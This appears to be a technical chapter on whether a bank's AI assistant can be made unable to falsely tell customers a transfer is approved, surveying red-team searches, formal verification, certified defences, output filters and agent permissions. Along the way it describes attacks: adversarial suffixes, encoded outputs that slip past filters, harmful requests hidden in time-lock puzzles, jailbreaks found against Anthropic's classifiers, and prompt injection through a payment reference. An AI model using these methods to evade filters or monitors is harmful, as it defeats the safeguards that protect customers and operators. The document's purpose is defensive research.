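A conversation found by changing how the model chooses tokens doesn't show that the bank's assistant would normally behave like that, because the assistant normally uses a different decoding rule. To learn how often the behaviour occurs, the bank would have to send the same messages to its unmodified assistant and count the responses that fit the description.

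### How a search finds the judge's mistakes

Like the earlier ARCA searches for toxic text, a search with an investigator finds some responses that the judge scores wrongly. Suppose the bank's judge flags every false approval and one in every thousand harmless responses. If one response in 100,000 is a false approval, about 99 of every 100 flagged responses are harmless. Training can make this worse, because the investigator gets the same reward for a wrongly flagged response as for a real false approval, and the wrongly flagged response may be easier to elicit.

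In the work on WeirdChat, an early judge for self-harm counted advice to put ice on the skin as a harmful recommendation. For harmful requests, Li and colleagues at first used the probability that the model would begin with an agreeable phrase as the reward. An agreeable opening doesn't guarantee a harmful response, so they added a judge to check that the response really was harmful. The investigators still exploited the judges.

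Staff can remove false alarms by reading the flagged responses, but it is harder to notice what a judge misses. If the bank's judge doesn't classify "All done, the money is on its way" as an approval, the investigator gets no reward for eliciting it and moves on to other prompts, so staff may never see the response. *Toward a public science of model behavior*, an essay from Transluce, recommends building judges from concrete examples of model behavior, since these reveal exceptions that are hard to anticipate. The bank's examples should include some responses that its judge rejected, chosen at random.

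### Realistic prompts and coverage

An investigator model can find only inputs that it is likely enough to write. An investigator trained on ordinary messages would almost never write "Quartz ledger:", the backdoor phrase that a search by single-token swaps also fails to find. PRBO wouldn't help much, because its reward stays flat until both words appear.

Fluency terms and filters narrow the search further, which suits the bank if its input set contains only what honest customers would type, but not if it also includes attackers' inputs. Rahn and colleagues describe the same trade-off, in which fixed sets of test prompts are too small to catch rare failures, while searches for exact prompts find failures too specific to turn up in real use.

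The Transluce essay describes two purposes for simulated conversations. To predict how a model will behave in use, testers should make the inputs as realistic as possible. To find out which part of an input causes a behaviour, they should vary the input widely, even if some versions are unnatural. The bank could run one search limited to fluent messages and another without that limit, and report the results separately.

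Searches can test only a small fraction of even the realistic messages. Rahn and colleagues found that failures can depend on a combination of language, topic and format, and that removing one attribute often makes the failure less frequent. If messages had 10,000 possible attributes, there would be about 4 × 10¹⁴ categories with four attributes each. A search limited to 102,400 messages, with 16 per category, could test 6,400 of them.

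## Can a proof cover every input?

A proof can cover every input when the network is small or the set of inputs is narrow. For a full-size language model, nobody yet has a proof that covers every message that fits in the bank's text box. Most methods compute a region that contains every possible output and check whether the target lies outside it, as in the earlier example of x(1 − x). Researchers call this verification, and they call a proof that holds for every input in a stated set a certificate.

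### Pushing a range through a network

A neural network alternates between weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions. The most common of these, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Interval propagation replaces each number in the network with a range and uses the earlier ranges to calculate the later ones.

Suppose a network's input x can be any number from 0 to 1. Two identical ReLU units receive x, and the network subtracts the second unit's output from the first's to produce its own output.

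1. Each unit outputs something between 0 and 1.
2. The smallest possible difference between two such numbers is 0 − 1 = −1, and the largest is 1 − 0 = 1.
3. The bound on the output is therefore [−1, 1].

The true output is always 0, because both units take the same x as input. Interval propagation treats the two units as if they could vary separately. The bound still proves that an output of 2 is unreachable, but it can't exclude 0.5. In a deep network, interval propagation ignores the dependence between units at every layer, and the ranges often grow too wide to exclude anything useful.

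### Linear bounds and splitting

Linear bound propagation stores formulas in x instead of plain ranges, so it keeps track of the fact that both units depend on the same x. When x is between 0 and 1, each ReLU unit outputs exactly x, so the difference between their outputs is x − x = 0.

If x can be anything from −1 to 1, ReLU bends at zero and no single straight line describes it. But two lines enclose it:

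ax ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2

The slope a can be any number from 0 to 1. The output is at most the upper line for the first unit minus the lower line for the second, which is (x + 1)/2 − ax. With a = 0, this expression can be as large as 1, which is no better than the interval bound. With a = 1/2, it equals 1/2 for every x. The same argument gives a lower bound of −1/2, so the bound shrinks to [−1/2, 1/2]. Verification programs search for slopes that give tighter bounds.

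Branch and bound removes the remaining error by splitting the problem into cases. If x is negative, both units output 0, and if x is positive, both output x. The difference is 0 in each case, which proves that no other output is reachable.

If a network has 50 units that can bend, splitting each into two linear cases might produce 2^50 combinations, or about 10^15. In practice, the program drops a case as soon as the bound on its output excludes the target, and splits only the cases that remain.

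### How large a network can be

An annual competition tests what these programs can do. Each problem consists of a network, a set of inputs, a property of the outputs and a time limit (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). A program must either prove that the property holds for every input in the set or produce an input that violates it.

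The main track had 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound. It solved 3,164 problems, 1,982 by proof and 1,182 by finding a violating input. The runner-up, vibecheck, solved 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

| Network | Parameters | Input set | Result for α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | an image with between one pixel and all of them perturbed | 18 of 18 proved |
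| Two small vision transformers | about 70,000 each | an image with every value changed by up to 1/255 | 123 of 200 proved |
| Two text classifiers (safeNLP) | about 4,000 each | boxes of sentence vectors | 418 proved, 662 violated, none left open |

Parameter count alone doesn't reliably predict how hard a network is to verify. The vision transformers have about 1/2,000 as many parameters as VGG-16, but α,β-CROWN left many of their problems unresolved. Attention uses more kinds of nonlinear function than a plain ReLU network does, and each kind needs its own method for computing bounds.

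Another program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. But the organisers had removed most problems with a known violating input, so the set would rarely reveal false proofs. ACT also gave ten wrong or unsupported answers on other problems, so 123 is the safer figure.

The text classifiers are the closest to the bank's situation. Their makers started with questions about whether a chatbot is human and requests for medical advice, and generated variants of each sentence with typos, changed words and rephrasing. Another model turned every variant into a vector of 30 numbers, and the makers drew the smallest box that contained all the vectors. A proof shows that the classifier gives every point in the box the same label.

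The box contains all the variants that the makers generated, but a customer's phrasing of the question might fall outside it. And a violating point may not correspond to any sentence, as in the earlier searches over embeddings.

### How hard the problem is in general

Deciding whether a ReLU network can reach a given output is NP-complete. For problems of this kind, a proposed solution is quick to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case.

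One of the competition's problem sets shows why, using a construction based on work by Katz and colleagues in 2017. It turns logical puzzles into networks. A puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. With 1 for true and 0 for false, this clause fails only when A is 0, B is 1 and C is 0. A single unit can detect the failure:

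ReLU(B − A − C)

This unit outputs 1 when the clause fails and 0 for every other combination of zeros and ones. Two more units for each variable can rule out values between 0 and 1, since ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) is positive between 0 and 1 and zero at both ends. An input that sets all these checks to zero exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A fast method that worked for every ReLU network would therefore solve every such puzzle and every other problem in the class.

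A problem that is hard in the worst case can still have easy instances. Four programs in the competition solved all 100 of these puzzles, which had up to 100 variables.

The results for transformers are worse. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) study transformers that read a text and return a number, as a filter might return 1 for "allow". They ask whether any text makes the transformer return 1, which is the reachability question for a single output. They prove that this problem is undecidable for one class of transformers, so no algorithm can answer it correctly for every transformer in the class.

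The proof relies on texts of unlimited length, position markers that can represent arbitrarily large numbers, and attention that puts all its weight on the highest-scoring positions. Such a transformer can check whether a text describes a valid solution to a tiling puzzle, and no algorithm can always tell whether such a puzzle has a solution. Even if the transformer's precision is limited to a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the text's length, no algorithm can always tell whether some input produces a given output.

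Two restrictions make the problem decidable. One is a limit on the length of the text, since an algorithm can then try every text. The problem is NP-complete if the limit is written in unary, where a limit of 1,000 takes 1,000 symbols. In binary, a limit of a million takes only 20 bits, so the texts can be exponentially longer than the problem's description. The problem is then complete for NEXPTIME, a much harder class.

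The other restriction is to use arithmetic with a fixed number of bits. This makes the problem decidable even for texts of any length, though the problem remains NEXPTIME-hard if the position markers can be arbitrary.

The bank's assistant has both restrictions, so the undecidability theorem doesn't apply to it, but trying all 10^4,699 messages is still infeasible. However, the hardness results concern the most difficult transformers in each class, and the bank has only one to check, which may be easier. Sälzer and colleagues note that the undecidability theorem doesn't rule out methods that return no answer in some cases. Linear bounds are one such method.

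### Adding noise to the input

Randomised smoothing, as described in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), builds a new classifier g from any classifier f without analysing the network's layers. To classify an input x, g runs f on many copies of x, each with random Gaussian noise added, and returns the most common answer.

Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and let p be the probability that f gives the top answer on a noisy copy. If p is above one half, g gives the same answer for every input within this distance of x:

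R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, that a normally distributed value falls below with probability p. With noise of 0.5 and a top-class probability of 0.99, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, so the radius is about 1.16.

The formula assumes the worst case, in which the boundary between two answers is flat. If 99% of the noise falls on x's side of a flat boundary, the boundary is 2.33 standard deviations away. Moving x by less than that keeps more than half of the noise on that side, so the majority answer stays the same. With a boundary of any other shape, x can move at least as far before the majority answer changes.

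Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network. A program estimates it from samples, so the certificate holds only with a stated confidence. For example, if 688 noisy copies in a row give the same answer, p is at least 0.99 with 99.9% confidence.

The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier g. The original classifier f may still change its answer within the radius, so anyone who wants the guarantee has to deploy the smoothed version, which requires repeated runs. The certificate also guarantees only that the answer stays the same, not that it is correct. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) even uses certified radii to measure the strength of attacks, by finding how large a region around an attack gets the same wrong label.

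Smoothing scales well. Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, against any change of length less than 0.5, where length is the square root of the sum of squared changes. In an image with 150,528 values between 0 and 1, even a radius of 1.16 allows every value to change at once by only 0.003, which is less than one of the 255 usual steps in brightness. The guarantee doesn't cover a photograph of the same object from another angle. Symmetric Gaussian noise certifies only round regions, according to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), and other researchers have developed uneven noise to certify regions of other shapes.

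### Substituted and inserted words

A customer can't change a message by 0.003, so certificates for text need differently defined sets.

One approach is to fix a list of synonyms for each word and prove that a classifier's label stays the same under every combination of replacements. In a 20-word message where each word has four synonyms, this covers 5^20 versions, or about 95 trillion. One way to cover them all at once is to draw a box around the vectors for each word and its synonyms, then compute bounds on the network's output for every input in those boxes.

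The set is huge, but it contains only messages with nearly the same meaning and the same word order. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, point out that a person attacking a chatbot has no reason to keep the changes small or inconspicuous. They can append a string of gibberish longer than the original request.

Their own method, erase-and-check, covers such additions using a filter that labels prompts as harmful or safe. Suppose the bank's filter flags the message "Tell me my transfer is approved", and an attacker hides the request by appending 20 tokens of gibberish. Erase-and-check removes one token from the end, then two, and so on up to 20, and runs the filter each time. The last version is the original message, which the filter flags, so erase-and-check rejects the whole prompt. This works for every suffix of up to 20 tokens,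 whatever algorithm found it.

The number of filter runs depends on where the attacker may put the extra tokens. The table gives the approximate number for a 100-token prompt with up to 20 added tokens.

| Where the added tokens can be | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 1,800 |
| Scattered anywhere | 7 × 10²⁰ |

If the bank allowed for only three scattered tokens, it would need about 167,000 runs.

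Kumar and colleagues tested two filters on a set of harmful requests. One that used Llama 2 flagged 92% of them, and a smaller model trained for the task flagged all of them. These figures are also the certified detection rates, because if a filter flags a request with nothing added, the procedure also flags it with any permitted addition. When it erased up to 20 tokens from the end, the procedure correctly passed 97% of safe prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with the smaller model.

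The certificate covers how the filter labels known harmful requests after an attacker adds tokens to them. If the attacker rewords the request, the original no longer appears among the shortened versions, and the guarantee doesn't apply. The bank has a worse problem. When an honest customer asks "has my rent gone through?", the filter should pass the message because it is harmless, but the assistant may still answer with a false approval. A filter on the assistant's responses would be more useful here.

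*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) offers a certificate for SmoothLLM, a defence that randomly changes some characters in each of several copies of a prompt and follows the majority of the results. If each copy is safe with probability 0.8, for example, at least three of five copies are safe with probability 0.94.

The probability for a single copy is hard to know. The certificate assumes that an attacker's suffix is "unstable", meaning that if at least k of its characters change, it still works with probability at most ε. This is plausible for gibberish, which often depends on exact tokens. But a readable sentence usually keeps its meaning despite a few typing errors, so an attack in plain English could violate the assumption. The guarantee therefore depends on how well the bank knows which suffixes attackers will use.

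### Enclosures for language models

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) passes sets of inputs through two small language models, BERT-tiny and the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, and encloses the resulting internal states in sets called constrained polynomial zonotopes. These sets record how quantities depend on shared inputs and which equations those quantities must satisfy.

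One such equation is that attention weights add up to 1. Suppose a head divides its attention among three tokens, with these bounds on the weights:

- between 0.5 and 0.7 for the first token
- between 0.3 and 0.5 for the second
- between 0.2 and 0.4 for the third

Taken separately, these bounds allow the first two tokens to tie at 0.5. But the weights sum to 1, and the first is at least 0.5 and the third at least 0.2, so the second can't exceed 0.3. The first token therefore always gets the most attention, by at least 0.2.

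The input sets are small balls around the embeddings of a given text. In 45 of 50 tests on GPT-2, the method found that the model's most likely next token remained more likely than the 19 closest alternatives throughout the ball. When the comparison included the rest of the vocabulary, the method found this in 20 of the 50 tests. These results fall slightly short of a strict proof because they depend on an error estimate from samples, which Zhang and colleagues double as a precaution.

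The balls are too small to matter for the bank. According to the researchers' calibration, their radius is 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest text with one token swapped, so the only text of the same length in each ball is the one at its centre. Staff could test that text by running the model once. The certificates do provide some information about the mechanism inside the model, which is what the researchers wanted to study.

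They also tried a much wider set on BERT-tiny, one that encloses five paraphrases of a sentence. This set is closer to how people vary their messages, but staff could again just test the five sentences it is built from.

### Proofs from an understanding of the model

Enclosures become loose because they don't account for why a network behaves as it does. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain this by identifying what the parts of a model compute. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used such explanations in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* to shorten proofs about small transformers that return the largest number in a list.

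Suppose each list has four numbers from 0 to 63. Running the model on all 64^4 lists, about 16.8 million, proves exactly how accurate it is. Suppose someone then finds that the model works by attending most to the largest number and copying whatever it attends to. A program can check the attention for each of the 4,096 pairs of numbers, and check the copying with about as many comparisons. It can then combine the worst cases into a lower bound on accuracy over all the lists, using about 8,000 checks instead of 16.8 million model runs.

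*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general scheme as a verifier program that takes the model's weights and an explanation and returns a worst-case bound on performance. Because the program checks the weights, a wrong explanation makes the bound weak but not false. The strength of the bound and the length of the proof therefore measure how good the explanation is.

Gross and colleagues found that understanding a model better led to shorter proofs. Wu and colleagues later studied networks that learn an abstract kind of arithmetic and found that a more detailed explanation of a network gave a tighter bound from a proof of the same length.

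A bound on accuracy can show that an output is unreachable only if the bound is 100%. If the proof shows that the model is right on at least 99.9% of the lists, up to 16,777 lists could still produce a wrong answer.

The main obstacle to proofs about larger models is what Gross and colleagues call "compounding structureless errors". An explanation of a model leaves out small parts of the computation that have no obvious pattern. The proof has to assume the worst case for each of them, and the resulting errors accumulate.

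The formula in *BlockCert* (2025) shows how quickly this can happen. The method replaces each block of a transformer with an approximation and bounds the total error. If block i adds an error of at most εᵢ, and block j can magnify a difference in its input by at most a factor Lⱼ, then the final error is at most the sum, over all blocks, of

εᵢ × (the product of Lⱼ for all later blocks)

Suppose each of three blocks adds an error of 0.01. If the blocks don't magnify differences, the total is 0.03. If each block can magnify differences tenfold, the total is 0.01 × 100 + 0.01 × 10 + 0.01 = 1.11. With 32 blocks that can each only double differences, the total is about 43 million, which is too large to rule anything out.

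A computer has checked the proof of this formula, but the numbers used in it for real language models come partly from measurements on sample texts, so *BlockCert* makes no claim about all inputs.

Another obstacle is that people had to write each compact proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) explains how to generate one from a crosscoder, a tool that describes a model's activity at many layers using one list of features. The proof treats each neuron as if a single dominant feature drove it and counts the influence of all other features as error.

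In a standard crosscoder for a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the dominant feature accounted for only 30% of the total on average. Penalising the other features during training raised this to 80% but increased reconstruction error by 20%. The proof gives an informative bound within a single layer, but over the whole model the error still multiplies from layer to layer until the bound is useless.

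### Proofs that a computer can check

Verification programs have bugs. In the 2026 competition, eight of the thirteen programs gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid violating input, and the winner had one such case. Anyone can check a violating input by running the network on it, but a report that no such input exists is much harder to check. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal for the competition is proofs that other software can verify.

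*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) brings this kind of checking to neural networks. It defines networks in Lean, a language in which a small trusted program checks every step of a proof. A fast outside program can search for the bounds, and Lean then checks them against the network's definition, so the result doesn't depend on the outside program being free of bugs. The system supports interval and linear bounds and includes definitions for attention.

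A checked proof can still apply to a different network from the one in use. Developers usually convert a network to another format before verifying it, and a mistake about padding or about which tokens the model may attend to can change the network without causing an error message. George and colleagues avoid some of these mistakes by using one definition both to run the network and to verify it, but the proof does not cover the fast code for graphics processors.

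Rounding causes a similar problem because most proofs assume exact arithmetic, while real hardware rounds. George and colleagues cite earlier work that used rounding errors to break supposedly verified networks. The bank's server load can also change the rounding, and with it which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher. A proof that "approved" never has the highest score would need to show that it always trails the highest-scoring token by more than the largest possible rounding error.

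## Can a system be built so that an output cannot be reached?

A bank can make an exact sentence unreachable by changing the software around its model, without analysing the model. Blocking every output with a given meaning is much harder, because the same message can be expressed in many ways. The bank can also limit the actions its assistant can take, and those limits hold whatever the assistant writes.

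### Blocking an exact sentence

The bank can program its decoder, the software that picks each token, to give probability zero to any token that would complete "your transfer is approved". After "your transfer is", the decoder has to pick something else, such as "pending". Engineers call this constrained decoding. The decoder can never complete the sentence, so no prompt can produce it under greedy decoding or sampling.

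The rule has to check the text, not single tokens, because the model might build "approved" from several smaller tokens. The decoder should add each candidate token to the text so far and reject the token if the result contains the banned sentence, ignoring capitalization and extra spaces.

Paraphrases would still get through. The bank can add them to its list, but each addition blocks only one wording, and readers would still understand an approval that was misspelt.

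A stricter decoder permits only responses that staff have read in advance. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) describes a version with templates, which are fixed sentences with blanks. The bank might use "Your transfer to [payee] is [status]". The model chooses the template and the payments system fills in the status, so an approval appears only when the payments system has recorded one. The bank also has to check the payee name, in case a customer names a payee "Sam is approved". Templates work, but they limit the assistant to questions that staff have anticipated, which makes it only a little more flexible than the original twelve buttons.

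### When the reader knows a code

A permitted sentence can carry a forbidden meaning if the user and the model share a code. Glukhov and colleagues base an impossibility proof on this. They consider a filter that checks only the response and must block anything the user can decode into a forbidden message. For any permitted response, such as "pending", and any forbidden one, such as "approved", some code swaps the two. A user who has asked the model to apply that code would read "pending" as "approved", so the filter has to block "pending" as well. The same argument applies to every other response, so if any response is forbidden, the filter has to block them all.

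The proof assumes that the model can apply any code a user describes and that the filter has no information about which code is in use. Glukhov and colleagues note that the proof doesn't cover filters that also read the prompt.

This is a small problem for the bank. A customer who asks the assistant to write "pending" for "approved" isn't misled, because they know the code, and everyone else takes "pending" literally. Codes matter much more when the forbidden content is information the user wants, since it is just as useful after decoding.

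### Comparing the response with permitted text

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don’t Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, let the assistant write freely and still prove something about every prompt. Their aim is to keep a system on its topic, so that a health chatbot, for example, won't help with tax fraud. Their algorithm, VALID, uses two models. A large model L reads the prompt x and writes a response y. A small guide model G, trained only on text about the permitted topic, then assigns a probability to y without seeing the prompt. The system shows y to the user only if

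log₂ [ L(y | x) / G(y) ] ≤ kN

where N is the number of tokens in y and k is a threshold that the operator chooses. If y fails this test, L tries again, up to T times in all, and then the system declines to answer. The threshold grows with N because the gap between the two models tends to widen with every token. With k at 5, L may consider each token up to 2⁵ = 32 times as likely as G does, on average.

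The upper bound takes three steps:

1. If the system accepts y, the rule implies that L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y).
2. In any one attempt, the probability that L writes y and the system accepts it is therefore at most 2^(kN) × G(y). If the system rejects y, this probability is zero.
3. There are at most T attempts, so the probability that the user sees y is at most T × 2^(kN) × G(y).

The prompt x doesn't appear in the final bound, so the bound holds for every prompt, including gibberish of any length.

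Suppose k is 5, T is 1 and the response has ten tokens. If the response is about tax fraud, a guide model G trained on health advice might give each token a probability of 1/1,000. The bound is (32/1,000)^10, or about 10⁻¹⁵. If the response is about headaches and G gives each token a probability of 1/20, the bound is (32/20)^10, or about 110. Since no probability exceeds 1, the certificate places no limit on this response.

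The rule rejects outputs that ordinary attacks make likely. For example, a request to repeat a sentence about tax fraud raises L(y | x) almost to 1, so the ratio is large and the rule rejects the response. The rule can accept the sentence only after a prompt that makes L very unlikely to write it.

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare, computing news and medical questions. They set k so that the system rejected 10% of on-topic responses. In all three tests, at least 95% of the off-topic responses then had a bound below 10⁻¹⁰.

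A stricter certificate makes the system reject more useful answers. On the medical task, the system had to reject about 15% of on-topic responses to limit every off-topic response in the test set to a probability of 10⁻⁵. The large model alone scored 73.4% on a medical benchmark. When an answer counted only if the system would also accept the correct explanation, the score fell to 66.7% with a limit of 10⁻⁵ and to 47.7% with a limit of 10⁻¹⁰.

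Each of these bounds applies to a single string. A service that handles ten requests a second receives about 315 million a year, so a response with a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ should appear less than once a year. But a thousand forbidden wordings with that bound could together appear about 315 times a year. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can add up the bounds for all forbidden responses, and use a finite test set instead. Even with a good guide model, the total might be too large to be useful. If G gave all forbidden ten-token responses a combined probability of one in a million, the bound on their total, with k at 5, would be about a billion, which rules nothing out because a probability can't exceed 1.

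Another reason VALID suits the bank badly is that a false approval is on topic. A guide model trained on ordinary banking messages would probably find "your transfer is approved" about as likely as "your transfer is pending". Emde and colleagues say that their guide models often can't separate similar sentences with opposite meanings. The guide model also isn't given the question, so it scores "Yes" the same whether it answers "Is the branch open on Saturday?" or falsely answers "Has my rent gone through?" The researchers suggest training the large model to repeat the subject in its answer, which would help with the missing question but not with similar sentences that have opposite meanings.

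### Steering a response before it goes wrong

The bank could also monitor a response while the model is writing it. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* presents a method for this, BRT-Align. BRT stands for "backward reachable tube", the engineers' name for the states that lead to a failure.

BRT-Align treats a response as a path through the model's internal vectors. After each token, it takes the vector zₜ for the latest token at one layer. A classifier scores the text so far, and the score ℓ(zₜ) is positive if the text is acceptable and zero or negative if it isn't. The value V(zₜ) is the lowest score from that point to the end of the response.

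Suppose the bank's classifier gives scores of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and −0.4 as the assistant writes the four words "your transfer is approved". The score turns negative only at the last word, but V is −0.4 from the first word. If the bank knew V, it could intervene before the customer saw anything false.

The later scores don't exist when the assistant writes the first word, so a small network predicts V from zₜ. It learns from recorded responses, working backwards from the end, because the value at each step is the lower of the current score and the next step's value. While the predicted V stays above a chosen threshold, BRT-Align does not intervene. When the predicted V falls to the threshold, BRT-Align tries small random changes to the vector and applies the one with the highest predicted V.

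The researchers tested this on offensive language in five open models. On Llama 2, the network flagged 98.5% of responses that would become offensive, but it also flagged about a quarter of the acceptable ones. Among prompts that had led to offensive responses, steering made 54% to 85% of the responses acceptable, depending on the model. The classifier that supplied the training scores also judged these results. Steering also made some text stranger. For example, one response included an invitation to imagine being "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm".

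An exact value function would settle what happens after a given prompt, but a learned one only predicts it and can be wrong on any prompt unlike its training data. An attacker can search for such prompts. The paper does not test the method against attackers who adapt to it, leaving that for future work. A single vector also leaves out much of what determines the rest of the response. Even if V were exact, there might be no small change that leads away from the failure.

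### Adding a filter

With greedy decoding, the bank can find the exact value for one prompt by letting the model finish its response and then scoring it. An output filter does much the same thing, then replaces the response with a refusal if necessary.

A filter changes the reachability question. The bank now needs to know:

Is there an input x in X and a response y in T such that the model produces y from x and the filter passes y?

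The system can't output any response in T if the filter catches them all, or if the model can't produce the ones that the filter misses. If the model copies text on request, though, it can probably produce any approval that the filter misses, because a customer can ask the assistant to repeat it. The bank should therefore search only for approvals that get past the filter.

The risk also depends on what the system does after it blocks a response. Suppose that, for some message, 90% of the assistant's responses are false approvals that the filter catches, 1% are false approvals that it misses, and 9% are harmless answers. If the system refuses after the first block, the customer sees a false approval with probability 1%. If it keeps sampling until a response passes, the probability is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%.

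*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the filters that Anthropic developed against requests for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The previous version checked prompts and responses separately. The new one reads each response together with its prompt, which would let a filter at the bank recognise when "Yes" is a false approval. To save computation, the system first screens every conversation with a simple formula applied to the model's internal vectors. It sends about 5.5% of conversations to a separate language model and then combines the two scores. A harmful response that the formula misses gets through, even if the language model would have caught it.

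Testers spent about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on the final system, which refused 0.05% of ordinary requests. They found one strategy that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, and none that worked on all eight. Testers of the previous version had found 13 such strategies in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7, and the chance of finding one or none would be about 12%. These counts alone therefore don't firmly establish that the final system is stronger.

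Results like these also depend on who is searching. In tests of an intermediate version, the paid testers found no strategy that worked on every question, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

### Theoretical limits on filters

Researchers have proposed several other limits on what filters can do, beyond those that follow from Vassilev's proof and Rice's theorem. Most apply to harder targets than the bank's.

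*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) constructs models for which no fast prompt filter works. The construction uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve. One such puzzle is to square a number many times, keeping only the remainder after division by n each time. Starting from 2 with n = 77, ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. Anyone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can take a shortcut. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 1,024, and 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16. When the primes are very large, cryptographers know of no shortcut that works without knowing the primes.

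In the construction, an attacker encrypts a harmful request and hides it in the word choices of an ordinary-looking prompt, along with a puzzle whose solution is the key. The model solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't solve the puzzle in time, so it can't tell this prompt from a harmless one.

The theorem proves that such models exist, but Ball and colleagues admit that their models' behavior is contrived. An ordinary assistant doesn't look for puzzles in a customer's choice of words, though somebody could tamper with a model to make it do so. The theorem also doesn't cover filters with access to the model's internal vectors, such as Anthropic's.

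A second theorem, about output filters, holds even for filters that run longer than the model. It applies when the harm depends on the solution to a puzzle hidden in the response. Ball and colleagues point out that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. The bank's target is close to this easy case, because a false approval misleads customers only if they can understand it.

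A user can also combine several permitted answers to learn something the system must not reveal. Suppose the bank's assistant must keep secret the amount above which the bank checks transfers for fraud, which is a whole number of pounds up to a million. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to find it, because 2^20 is slightly more than a million. A filter that checks each answer separately would not block any of them, because "yes" and "no" are permitted words.

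*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) proves that a system can limit the total leak, but that doing so makes it less useful. One of the paper's mechanisms gives the real answer with probability t and an empty response otherwise. If an answer can leak at most one bit, and the bank allows 0.05 bits per answer, t is 0.05. Twenty answers that depend only on the secret amount then leak at most one bit in total, on average. But honest customers whose questions go through this mechanism get a real answer only one time in twenty. A more general theorem allows more useful systems if what honest users want to know has little to do with the secret.

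*On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay, 2026) argues that training can't completely remove harmful outputs if it only shifts probability between outputs. This is true of plain sampling, which leaves every string some chance, but not of a decoder that sets some probabilities to zero. In the paper's experiments, using more computation for filtering reduced the rate of harmful outputs until it levelled off above zero. The filters were simple, and the researchers used keywords to identify harmful outputs, so this is weak evidence about better filters.

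### What an agent is able to do

An agent is a model that can act by calling tools, such as a program that sends payments. If the bank's assistant has no such tool and no other route to the payments system, it can't move money, whatever a customer types or the assistant writes in reply. The bank can establish this without examining the model's weights, but it has to enforce the restriction in ordinary software that the model can't change.

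Even if a system restricts each action, a series of permitted actions can add up to something the restrictions were meant to prevent. Suppose the assistant can send up to £50 at a time to payees the customer has already saved. It can't send £5,000 to a stranger, but it might send £50 to the customer's landlord a hundred times. A daily limit would prevent that. The assistant also must not be able to save new payees, or it could add a stranger and then pay them.

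Glukhov and colleagues adapt security levels from older work on computer security. A tool carries out instructions only from users or models at its own level or higher. A model may read data only from its own level or higher, because language models can't reliably tell data from instructions. In the earlier example, where a stranger sends a customer one cent with a carefully worded payment reference, an assistant that can send payments isn't allowed to read the reference.

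But then the assistant can't answer customers who ask what their incoming payments are for. A second model without access to payments can partly fix this by reading the reference and picking one label from a fixed list, such as "rent" or "refund". The assistant sees only the label. The stranger may still cause the second model to pick the wrong label, but can't pass any other text to the assistant.

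These permissions don't stop the assistant from writing "your transfer is approved". No money moves, but a customer who believes the sentence may miss a rent deadline.

Permissions sometimes depend on information that might be wrong, and *CAGE* (2026) proves that checking each uncertainty separately isn't enough. Suppose the limit is £1,000 for a known payee and £900 for a new one. An assistant is about to send foreign currency to a payee listed as known. The transfer is worth £870 at the listed exchange rate, but an error in the rate could change that by up to £50. If only the exchange rate is wrong, the transfer is worth at most £920, within the £1,000 limit. If only the payee's status is wrong, £870 is still within the £900 limit. Both checks pass, but if both pieces of information are wrong, the assistant could send £920 to a new payee, which is over the limit.

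## How probable is an output when nobody is searching for it?

Filters and permissions reduce the number of false approvals but may not eliminate them, so the bank also needs to know how often customers will see one. Knowing whether an assistant can produce a false approval is often little help, because under plain sampling every assistant can. In *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about long conversations. They expect every model to produce something catastrophic in some conversation, so they compare models by how often this happens.

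### Two sources of chance

Chance enters through the message that a customer happens to send and through the response that the assistant happens to sample. If D(x) is the probability of receiving message x and p(x) is its elicitation probability, the rate of false approvals per message is the sum over all messages of

D(x) × p(x)

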